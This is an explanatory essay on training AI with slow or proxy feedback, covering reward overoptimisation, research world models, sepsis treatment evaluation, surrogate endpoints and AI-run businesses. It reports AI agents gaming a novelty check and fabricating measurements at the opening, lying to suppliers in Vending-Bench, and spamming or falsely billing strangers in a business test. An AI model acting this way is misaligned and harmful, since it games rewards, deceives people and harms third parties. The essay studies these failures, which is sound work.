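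An agent can also find such weaknesses without training. In one run of *Material Discovery Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating blocks, which the novelty check accepted as different materials. In another run, it made up the thermal conductivity in 15 consecutive submissions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Because human judgments are expensive, they let one large reward model define the true score and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small ones and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. When the language model wrote many answers and the proxy picked the best one, the true gain followed this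 formula:

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α represents the benefit of early optimisation, and β represents the damage that builds up later. The true gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d replacing d inside the brackets. Training the proxy on more data raised the true score and reduced the damage.

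Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in true score. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent, bell-shaped noise with the same variance as the true score, choosing answers with high proxy scores raises the true score half as much as the proxy score. For the true score to fall, the proxy must have occasional extreme errors or be systematically wrong about unusual answers, which heavy optimisation finds.

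Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of real feedback can support. If M is the number of real comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, so the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. The amount of optimisation worth allowing grows only with log M. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted very well. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but any faster growth fitted much worse. The theory assumes that the developer picks the comparisons without knowing which answers are good, so a cleverer choice might give a larger gain.

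### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Learned predictors suit experiments on language models because each experiment takes a lot of computing time and ends in a clear number. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 such experiments, which had used 171,862 GPU-hours. They gave a language model written descriptions of proposed changes and asked how much each would help. This kind of predictor is called a *research world model*.

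Claude Opus 5's ranking of the proposals had an average correlation of 0.51 with their real ranking when it saw no past results, and 0.77 when it read past results from the same setting. When it picked three of 16 candidates to run, past results reduced the shortfall from the best candidate by 58%. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while providing past results at low effort raised it to 0.89.

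Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used such a predictor as the reward for training. They estimate that a run with 25,600 proposals would cost over $16 million if a real experiment had to check each one. Their method works as follows:

1. The team ran 100 real experiments on small language models and placed the results in the input of the predictor, GPT-6 Sol, whose weights never change.
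2. The model in training, Qwen3.8-27B, read a description of a small language model and up to eight earlier results, then wrote eight proposals for improving it.
3. The predictor estimated how much each proposal would help, and a variant of GRPO reinforced the better ones.
4. After 16, 40 and 64 updates, the team ran about 30 to 40 of the highest-rated recent proposals for real and added the results to the predictor's input.

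The reward is the predicted gain divided by the typical variation for that task, limited to between −6 and 6. This keeps a few tasks or extreme predictions from dominating training. A small bonus encourages unusual ideas. A repeated proposal ranks below every new one, and a proposal that can't be implemented gets −6. The method also omits the division by the standard deviation, which causes problems in standard GRPO.

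By the 96th update, the predictor had scored about 24,600 proposals, and Lin and colleagues had run only 100 of them. They then tested the trained model with real experiments on tasks that were not in its training. The table covers the 60 test situations with ordinary language models. The gain is the reduction in prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Source of proposals | Average real gain | Harmful proposals |
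|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| The same model with 300 past results to read | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results to read | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39% |

The project, including training, cost about $56,000, slightly less than the 300 experiments behind the second and fourth rows. However, 12 situations from one family of models account for almost four fifths of the trained model's average. Without them, it scores 4.4, against 3.1 for GPT-6 Sol. It also beat GPT-6 Sol with past results in only 52% of situations, so its typical advantage is small. But when Lin and colleagues excluded that family from training, a newly trained model still averaged 53.7 on it, compared with 21.6 for the best alternative.

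They also trained a version whose predictor never received new results. After 16 updates, this predictor picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. After 128 updates it was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance, because the model had learned to write proposals that the predictor overrated. One such proposal changed how much text a small model processes per update. The predictor predicted that this change would help, but it did harm, and its share of the proposals for one family of models rose from about 30% to 79%. In the main run, the first round of real tests included seven such proposals, five of which did harm. The predictor then corrected its estimate, and the share fell to 8%.

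### Which proposals to test, and how often

*Active learning* means choosing each test according to what its result would teach. A common rule gives each candidate a priority:

priority = predicted result + k × uncertainty of the prediction

A larger k puts more weight on exploring. With k = 1, a candidate with a predicted result of 6 and an uncertainty of 4 ranks above one with a predicted result of 8 and an uncertainty of 1. The laboratory may get a worse result today, but it learns more about a region where the predictor is less certain.

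Lin and colleagues used a simpler rule, testing the highest-rated proposals because training was about to reinforce them. When they picked proposals at random instead, the trained model's average gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8. A single family of models, OLMo-3, accounts for the entire difference, which weakens the evidence for the rule. In that family, the random selection happened to include a change that helped on one training task but hurt performance on the test tasks, and the predictor generalised from that one success.

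Testing only highly rated candidates also can't reveal good ones that the proxy wrongly rejects, so a laboratory can set aside a few tests for rejected candidates. Li and colleagues, for example, tried to make HfZrRe, which ElementsClaw had rejected as unstable, and it separated into different substances as predicted. Practical limits also affect which candidates a laboratory tests. Prein and colleagues narrowed 4.4 million computed structures to 80 targets, then chose 24 with recipes similar enough to share a furnace. Eight samples stuck to their containers. Seven of the other 16 were the intended material, though most of those seven were already known.

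How often to refresh the proxy depends on how quickly its errors grow and how long a real test takes. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to solve data-science competitions, using a language model to predict the scores. Throughout training, they also ran real tests on about 10% of the groups of attempts. At every update, they fitted a curve from predicted to real scores to remove systematic error, and gave the real results more weight when the predictions became less reliable.

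| Training of the smaller agent | GPU-hours | Average competition percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests only | 883 | 15.2 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 |
| Predictions corrected with 10% real tests | 286 | 16.4 |

Mixing in the real results without the corrections gave only 13.5. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, a proxy's systematic error holds down the final score however long training continues, and that regular correction shrinks this effect towards zero.

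Such frequent correction is practical only when real tests are quick, because results that take weeks would describe an outdated version of the model. The occasional refreshes used by Lin and colleagues suit slow tests better. Their model wrote its proposals in 12 batches. If each round of real tests took 21 days, testing every batch would take 252 days. Their method needed four rounds, including the initial 100 experiments, so it would take 84 days.

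## Medicine and business: distant outcomes and options never tried

A doctor who gives a patient one drug can't go back to the same point in the illness and try another, and a bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A laboratory, by contrast, can still test a recipe it rejected earlier. The outcomes that doctors and companies do see often come late or rarely, and they have many causes besides the decision. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't reveal the missing outcomes, because each record covers only the option that somebody chose.

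### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

A model can learn to predict a patient's risk of dying much as it learns to forecast events, since every patient either survives or dies. But the editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* points out that a doctor can know a patient is at risk without knowing how to reduce the risk. The doctor also needs to predict what each treatment would do, and that prediction is as hard to check as a causal forecast.

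An accurate prediction can lead to bad advice. Suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and a drug helps both groups. Among the severely ill, 40% of the 80 who get the drug die, compared with 50% of the 20 who don't. Among the mildly ill, 5% of the 20 who get it die, compared with 10% of the 80 who don't. Overall, 33 of the 100 treated patients die, but only 18 of the 100 untreated ones do, because doctors gave the drug mostly to the severely ill. A model whose only input is whether a patient took the drug will correctly predict more deaths among treated patients, and a system that picks the option with the lower predicted risk will withhold a useful drug.

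Severity is a *confounder* here, a factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. Comparing patients of equal severity solves the problem if the hospital recorded severity. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warn that no statistical test can show that the records include every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

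### Judging a treatment rule from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a decision rule would have done, using records of decisions that people made under another rule. The basic method gives each past patient a weight and averages the weighted outcomes:

estimated value = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (weight of patient n × outcome of patient n)

weight = product, over all decisions, of (probability that the new rule picks the recorded treatment ÷ probability that the doctors picked it)

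This is the importance ratio that corrects for outdated rollouts, with treatments in place of tokens, and it fails in the same way. Suppose the new rule recommends exactly one treatment at each step. If a patient's doctors chose a different treatment even once, that patient's weight becomes zero, so the estimate uses only patients whose doctors matched the rule's recommendation every time. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients remain.

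| Decisions per patient | Doctors agree with the rule 50% of the time | Doctors agree 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 5,120 |
| 5 | About 313 | About 3,277 |
| 10 | About 10 | About 1,074 |
| 13 | About 1 | About 550 |

With 13 decisions and 50% agreement at each, the estimate rests on one patient with a weight of 8,192. Researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, which keeps the estimate within a sensible range. But if that one patient lived, the estimated survival rate under the rule would be 100%.

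The doctors' probabilities also have to be estimated, because hospitals record what doctors did, not how likely they were to do it. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) estimated them with four kinds of statistical model. Small errors in these estimates compound over a sequence of decisions, just as small changes in token probabilities do. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) limited each patient's weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10 billion.

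### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. If blood pressure stays low despite intravenous fluids, the patient is in septic shock, and doctors add *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and specialists still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

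Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions. Every four hours, it sorted a patient's condition into one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. The researchers built 500 versions, kept the one whose estimated value had the best lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,000 admissions to other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the system recommended.

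Three members of the AI Clinician team had already helped to show how weak both kinds of evidence can be, in a paper with Gottesman and colleagues. They trained a similar rule on sepsis patients from the database that the AI Clinician learned from. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received every treatment the rule recommended. Their stays averaged about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for all patients, so the evaluation largely ignored long and complicated illnesses. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

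One estimator gave its highest score to the policy of never giving either treatment. It counted only patients whose doctors had given them neither, and those patients were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem for a rule that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from these patients, so the weights given to them in the estimate fall towards zero and most of the deaths drop out of the calculation.

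Evidence from matching doses is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and found the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. But they got similar curves when they replaced the recommendations with random doses or no treatment at all. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so any rule that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the doses that surviving patients received.

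A developer can instead build a statistical model of the illness and try the rule on simulated patients. This gives steadier estimates, but in the test by Gottesman and colleagues the estimate for their rule was about 70, when a stay of average length with no deaths would score only about 50. The learned rule was also unstable. When they sorted patients into 100 states from a different random starting point, the new rule agreed with the old one on only 26% of treatment choices.

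In 2019, a group led by Russell Jeter questioned the AI Clinician because a policy of giving no drugs beat the doctors in most of the group's evaluations. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this estimate is based on only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician can't benefit from the same flaw, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. The reply makes a general bias towards withholding drugs unlikely, but it doesn't show that the few patients with large weights were typical.

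Komorowski and colleagues also noted that in two thirds of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. This keeps the system away from treatments nobody has tried, but 5% is still a very low rate of agreement for evaluation. If doctors choose the recommended treatment 5% of the time at each of three steps, only one patient in 8,000 will have received it at all three. They described the system as nowhere near ready for use on patients and called for prospective tests.

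Gottesman and colleagues conclude that medical records can help identify the best of the decisions doctors already make, but can't reveal a brilliant treatment that no doctor has tried.

### Patient records and trial results since 2025

Newer studies often address narrower questions. The 2025 OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, which doctors usually add after a first vasopressor. At each step, the system chooses only whether to start the drug or wait, so the actual treatment of many more patients matches its rule than when a system picks among 25 dose combinations. According to *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, the study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio of 0.81 for death if doctors had followed the rule (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group with a 40% death rate, that would lower the rate to about 35%.

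An unrecorded difference between patients could still explain the result. *ABC'S of AI* introduces the *E-value*, which measures how strong such a difference would have to be, and uses 1.46 as its example. The standard formula also gives 1.46 for an odds ratio of 0.81 when deaths are common. An unrecorded difference linked to both the timing of vasopressin and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46 would therefore be enough to produce the whole apparent benefit. A doctor's impression that a patient is getting worse could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

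*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* describes both major randomised trials of adding vasopressin as inconclusive. A newer trial, VASSPR, compares two rules for starting the drug, one at a low dose of other vasopressors and the other at a dose four times as high. Its result bears directly on whether starting earlier helps, though the trial doesn't test the OVISS model.

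Other developers train on the results of whole trials. *DeepImagine* (2026) reports that language models predict trial outcomes poorly when asked directly, and that showing them similar past trials brings only small and unstable gains. Its method starts from a related trial with a known result and has the model work out how the result would change if one factor were different. Models trained this way clearly beat models trained to predict the outcome directly.

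*ClinicalReTrial* (2026) uses predictions to improve the design of clinical trials. Three predictors estimate whether a trial will succeed in enrolment, safety and efficacy, and their probabilities serve as the reward for agents that rewrite the trial's plan. The researchers call this a reliable proxy because each predictor scored above 0.75 on PR-AUC, a measure of how well it picks out positive cases. A predictor that guesses at random scores about the share of positive cases, so how good 0.75 is depends on that share. More importantly, a predictor can be accurate on existing trials and still be wrong about the effect of changing one. If trials with strict entry rules succeed more often because well-funded companies tend to run them, tightening the rules won't help. Earlier work on over-optimised proxies suggests that an agent rewarded for raising the predicted probability will make such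 changes anyway.

### Surrogate endpoints

A trial can get its answer sooner by measuring a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of survival or another outcome that patients care about. The surrogate must do more than predict the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition is:

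P(true outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(true outcome | surrogate)

Once a patient's surrogate measurement is known, also knowing which treatment they received does not improve the prediction of the outcome. All of the treatment's effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. The treatment must also affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome.

Prentice's condition failed in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppress these beats. CAST enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already been shown to suppress the extra beats, which served as the surrogate, then randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. In the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs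 died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs could also provoke fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm. So among patients whose heartbeats looked equally regular, those on the drugs were in more danger, which Prentice's condition rules out.

Komorowski and colleagues rewarded their model for 90-day survival, despite the delay, because in intensive care, too, treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes worsened survival. In the ARDSNet trial they cite, patients with injured lungs who got smaller breaths from their ventilators had less oxygen in their blood at first than those who got larger breaths, but fewer of them died (31% compared with 40%). A model rewarded for oxygen levels would have learned to give the larger breaths.

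Regulators still accept some surrogates, because patients can die while waiting for longer trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a surrogate as validated when many trials have shown that treatments which improve it also improve the real outcome, as with blood pressure and strokes. Since 1992, it has also granted *accelerated approval* to treatments for serious diseases based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It generally requires the company to run further trials to confirm the benefit. In 2008, the FDA approved bevacizumab this way for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth. Later trials found no improvement in survival, and in 2011 the FDA withdrew the approval for that use.

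A surrogate that works for one kind of drug may fail for another, since a new drug can harm patients in a new way. Validating a surrogate therefore depends on earlier trials that waited for the true outcome.

### How long trials take

The FDA gives these typical figures for the three phases before approval:

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
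| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work in a large group? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the shares shows that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Better predictions of which drugs will fail could therefore save a lot of time, even if each trial took as long as before, by freeing patients and money for the other drugs. AI could also speed up the work around a trial, such as finding eligible patients, choosing hospitals, checking data and writing reports to regulators.

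The trial itself has to run until enough patients have had the outcome it measures. Suppose a drug reduces the death rate by a quarter. By a standard formula, researchers need about 380 deaths in total to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If around 10% of the patients die each year, a trial with 1,000 patients takes about four and a half years to reach that number, once everybody has enrolled. With 4,000 patients it takes just under a year. Enrolling more patients therefore shortens the trial, much as a forecaster gets results sooner by keeping more questions open, but there may not be 4,000 people with a rare disease to enroll, however much the researchers spend. And if the drug takes two years to have any effect, even a larger trial can't detect the effect after one year.

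A trial can be fast when patients are plentiful and the outcome comes quickly. The British RECOVERY trial began enrolling people in hospital with COVID-19 in March 2020 and counted deaths within 28 days. By June, it had shown in more than 6,400 patients that the steroid dexamethasone reduced these deaths. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia can't be that fast, whatever software its organisers use, because the disease develops over many years.

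### A/B tests and the surrogate index

Online companies can run randomised trials far more easily than hospitals. In an *A/B test*, software randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares the results. The test shows the average effect of switching everyone from one version to the other, but not what a particular visitor would have done with the version they didn't see.

Even so, small improvements take many visitors to detect. Suppose 4% of visitors buy something and a new page raises this to 4.2%. Detecting that increase takes about 154,000 visitors for each version, by the formula used earlier for forecasts. A shop with 20,000 visitors a day would need just over two weeks, while one with 200 a day would need more than four years. Both shops learn within a few minutes whether a visitor buys, so the difference comes entirely from the number of visitors per day.

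What a company usually wants to know is how a change affects revenue over several years, and more visitors don't make those years pass faster. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to estimate such effects early in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). A company first uses older customers' records to learn how several short-term measures together predict the long-term outcome. It then calculates the prediction for every customer in a new experiment:

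surrogate index = expected long-term outcome, given the short-term measures and the customer's background

estimated long-term effect = average index with the change − average index without it

Suppose past customers who bought twice in their first month went on to spend $300 over three years, those who bought once spent $120, and those who bought nothing spent $20. In a new experiment, offering free returns raises the share who buy twice from 10% to 12% and the share who buy once from 20% to 22%. The average index rises from $68.00 to $75.60, so after one month the company can estimate a three-year gain of $7.60 per customer.

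The estimate is correct only under three assumptions. First, the company must assign the change at random or account for everything that influenced who got it. Second, the change must affect long-term spending only through the short-term measures, which is Prentice's condition applied to a set of measures. Third, those measures must predict the long-term outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older records. If free returns only lead customers to buy this month what they would have bought next month, the second assumption fails and the gain may not exist. Using several measures makes this assumption more plausible, because a side effect that one measure misses may show up in another.

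Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had assigned people at random and tracked them for nine years. Using only the first year and a half of employment data, they accurately estimated the programme's effect on employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had used the full nine years of data. The errors are smaller because the index leaves out chance events in later years that are unrelated to the programme. The result is encouraging for similar programmes, but early employment is an unusually natural predictor of later employment. A company with a new kind of product also has no past customers whose long-term behaviour it could learn from.

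### Simulated businesses

A simulator can rerun the same year with different decisions, which a real company can't do. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests language models by having them run a simulated vending machine. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and it rarely recovered.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company behind the original, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported these averages in late September:

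| Model | Final balance | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not stated |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so models still have a lot of room to improve.

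Training in the simulator would be expensive, because a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. Outside users pay $104 to run GPT-6 Sol for one simulated year. At that price, the 512 attempts in an update the size of DeepSeek's would cost about $53,000, and all 10,400 updates would cost about $550 million. A developer pays less than that to run its own model and would probably train it on shorter periods. Even then, the training method would have to identify from the final balance which of thousands of messages had helped.

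The simulator also rewards behaviour that its makers don't want. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid, reduced them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, a new supplier matched prices that the model had made up. The score is only the bank balance, so training on it would reinforce lies that raise the balance. In the real world, a supplier might find out and refuse to deal with the company again.

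Familiarity with the test causes a different problem. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026; roughly, "AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude guesses it's an exam and comes 12th"). The model recognised the test and recalled from the published paper that every product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the exam. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. The suspicion may not have caused the poor result, but a model's score is weak evidence of how it would treat real customers if it suspects the ones in the test are fake.

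### Real shops and real money

In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money. In a second phase, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures for checking costs did considerably better. However, the shop had no rent or wages to pay, and its customers were unusual because they worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the model's limits.

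A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices fared worse. Futurism reports that its AI started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents in real businesses had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in.

More recent models have had to invent their own businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven leading models each received $300 and a computer. None earned anything in 72 hours, and most spent the majority of that time in long pauses they had set themselves.

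In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* published the results of 15 online businesses, all of which lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

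Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. Profit after 77 hours is a poor surrogate for what a business will earn over its lifetime, because a new company pays for advertising before it has regular customers. A model trained on this reward would learn to avoid the early spending needed to start a business.

The three-day test still gave some useful feedback. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for businesses run by people. Its eleven sales imply about 650 clicks, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between 0.9% and 3%. The test was therefore long enough to show a weakness in selling, but far too short to show which business ideas were good.

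### Why fast feedback from trading teaches little

It can take years to tell whether a trading strategy works, even though a trader knows within seconds whether a price has moved the right way, because most of the movement is noise. Suppose a strategy's true average return is 5% a year above that of a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 10%. On an average day it gains 0.02%, while typical daily swings are about 0.63%. It takes 16 years for the average gain to reach two standard errors, the level at which luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

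A hundred unrelated strategies of this quality would provide in about two months the evidence that one provides in 16 years, but unrelated bets are hard to find because the prices of many shares rise and fall together. Measuring one strategy's results every second doesn't shorten the 16 years, because it only divides the same gains and swings into smaller pieces. Profitable patterns also tend to fade as other traders discover them, so a strategy may stop working before anyone has enough data to confirm that it worked.

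Good forecasts don't guarantee good trades either. Xu and colleagues note that the M6 competition, in which teams both forecast and invested, highlighted the difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions. A trader also has to decide how much to stake, pay the costs of each trade, and know something that isn't yet reflected in the price.

### Limits on experiments with people

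Reinforcement learning improves by trying actions that may turn out badly. In medicine, researchers need permission to try such actions. Slovenia's national ethics committee approved the trial described in *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)* before it began, and every participant must give written consent. People in septic shock are often too ill to decide, so the VANISH trial of vasopressin also accepted consent from legal representatives, according to *Proenkephalin A and Heterogeneity of Hydrocortisone Treatment Effect in Septic Shock*.

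Ethics committees generally allow random assignment only when experts don't know which option is better, which restricts what a trial can compare. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a comparison of two thresholds for starting vasopressin, both within current practice, and doctors may depart from the assigned one when a patient needs something else. Researchers would not get permission to withhold all vasopressors so that an algorithm could learn what happens without them. Independent monitors can also stop a trial early if one group is doing clearly worse, as happened in CAST, so even a permitted comparison may end before it produces all the data a developer wants.

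Companies have more freedom to experiment on their customers, but they still face limits. In 2012, Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 users saw, to test whether moods spread online. When the study appeared in 2014, many people objected that the users had never knowingly agreed to take part, and the journal published an expression of concern. US law forbids lenders from discriminating by race or sex, even in an experiment. In the European Union, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to face fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as a refusal of credit.

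Autonomous agents can contact many people before anyone has considered whether those people consent. In Bottleneck Labs' test, one model collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them unwanted messages, and another billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and closed the accounts. Andon Labs barred its agents from contacting strangers. This protected the public but removed one way new businesses usually find out whether anybody wants their product.

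## Skill carried over from domains with fast feedback

Slow feedback would matter less if a model could learn to reason on tasks that a machine can check in seconds, then apply that skill to medicine, business or laboratory science. With enough of this carryover, called *transfer*, a developer would need only a few real outcomes to correct the skills the model already has.

Commercial agents probably depend on transfer already. OpenAI says it trained Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, on tasks that require a browser and Python. In the Interconnects essay on reinforcement learning, Lambert takes this to mean that the model practised the short steps of an investigation and received no reward for the finished report. If, as Ord hypothesises, reinforcement learning mainly deepens the skills it trains, such transfer probably has limits.

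### Four routes and how to tell them apart

Training on tasks with fast feedback could help a model with slower ones by improving its reasoning, knowledge, use of tools and literature, or choice of experiments. A researcher could test this by taking two copies of a model, training only one on mathematics and code, and comparing them on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. If the trained copy does better, the researcher can vary the test to find out why.

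| Route | Change to the test | Result if this route explains the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Ask about an invented system, with every relevant fact in the prompt | The advantage remains |
| Better use of tools and literature | Give both copies the same documents and no search | The advantage shrinks |
| Wider knowledge | Replace the names of genes, materials or companies with meaningless labels | The advantage shrinks |
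| Better choice of experiments | Give both copies results from the same experiments | The advantage shrinks |

Models gain wider knowledge mostly from pretraining on more text, which doesn't require checking answers. If a newer model does better only because it was trained on more text, its success isn't evidence for or against transfer from mathematics.

The researcher should also count how many real outcomes each copy needs to reach a given score. Suppose the untrained copy needs 10,000. If practice in mathematics gives the model a head start equal to 2,000 outcomes, the trained copy needs 8,000. If practice instead lets the model learn twice as much from each outcome, the trained copy needs 5,000. The difference grows for harder goals. If the untrained copy needs 100,000 outcomes, the head start still saves only 2,000, but faster learning saves 50,000.

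Maggie Huan and colleagues ran part of this experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained copies of one Qwen model on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and others by imitating written solutions. Reinforcement learning also improved performance in other domains, while imitation often reduced it. They also tested more than 20 publicly available models, and most of those that had become good at mathematics showed little gain elsewhere. The other domains included science questions, programming and planning, where answers are also quick to check, so the study doesn't show that skill transfers to tasks with slow feedback.

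The forecasting results described earlier suggest that a model trained in domains with fast feedback still has a lot to learn in domains where feedback is slow. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, yet the model forecast poorly until Turtel and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 real events. The earlier training may still have helped it learn from so few events. Testing that would require taking a copy of the model without the earlier reinforcement learning and training it on the same events.

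### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they carry them out. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next.

The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training text, fine-tuning a language model and predicting human preferences. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre chip, and runs one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard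 for comparison:

compute multiplier = computing hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model would take about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

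The best models' multiplier, which measures time saved, has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of speeding up. The two rates can differ because improvements get harder to find as an attempt goes on. If an expert spent the last 20 hours on one small improvement, a model that finishes only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's score in half the time.

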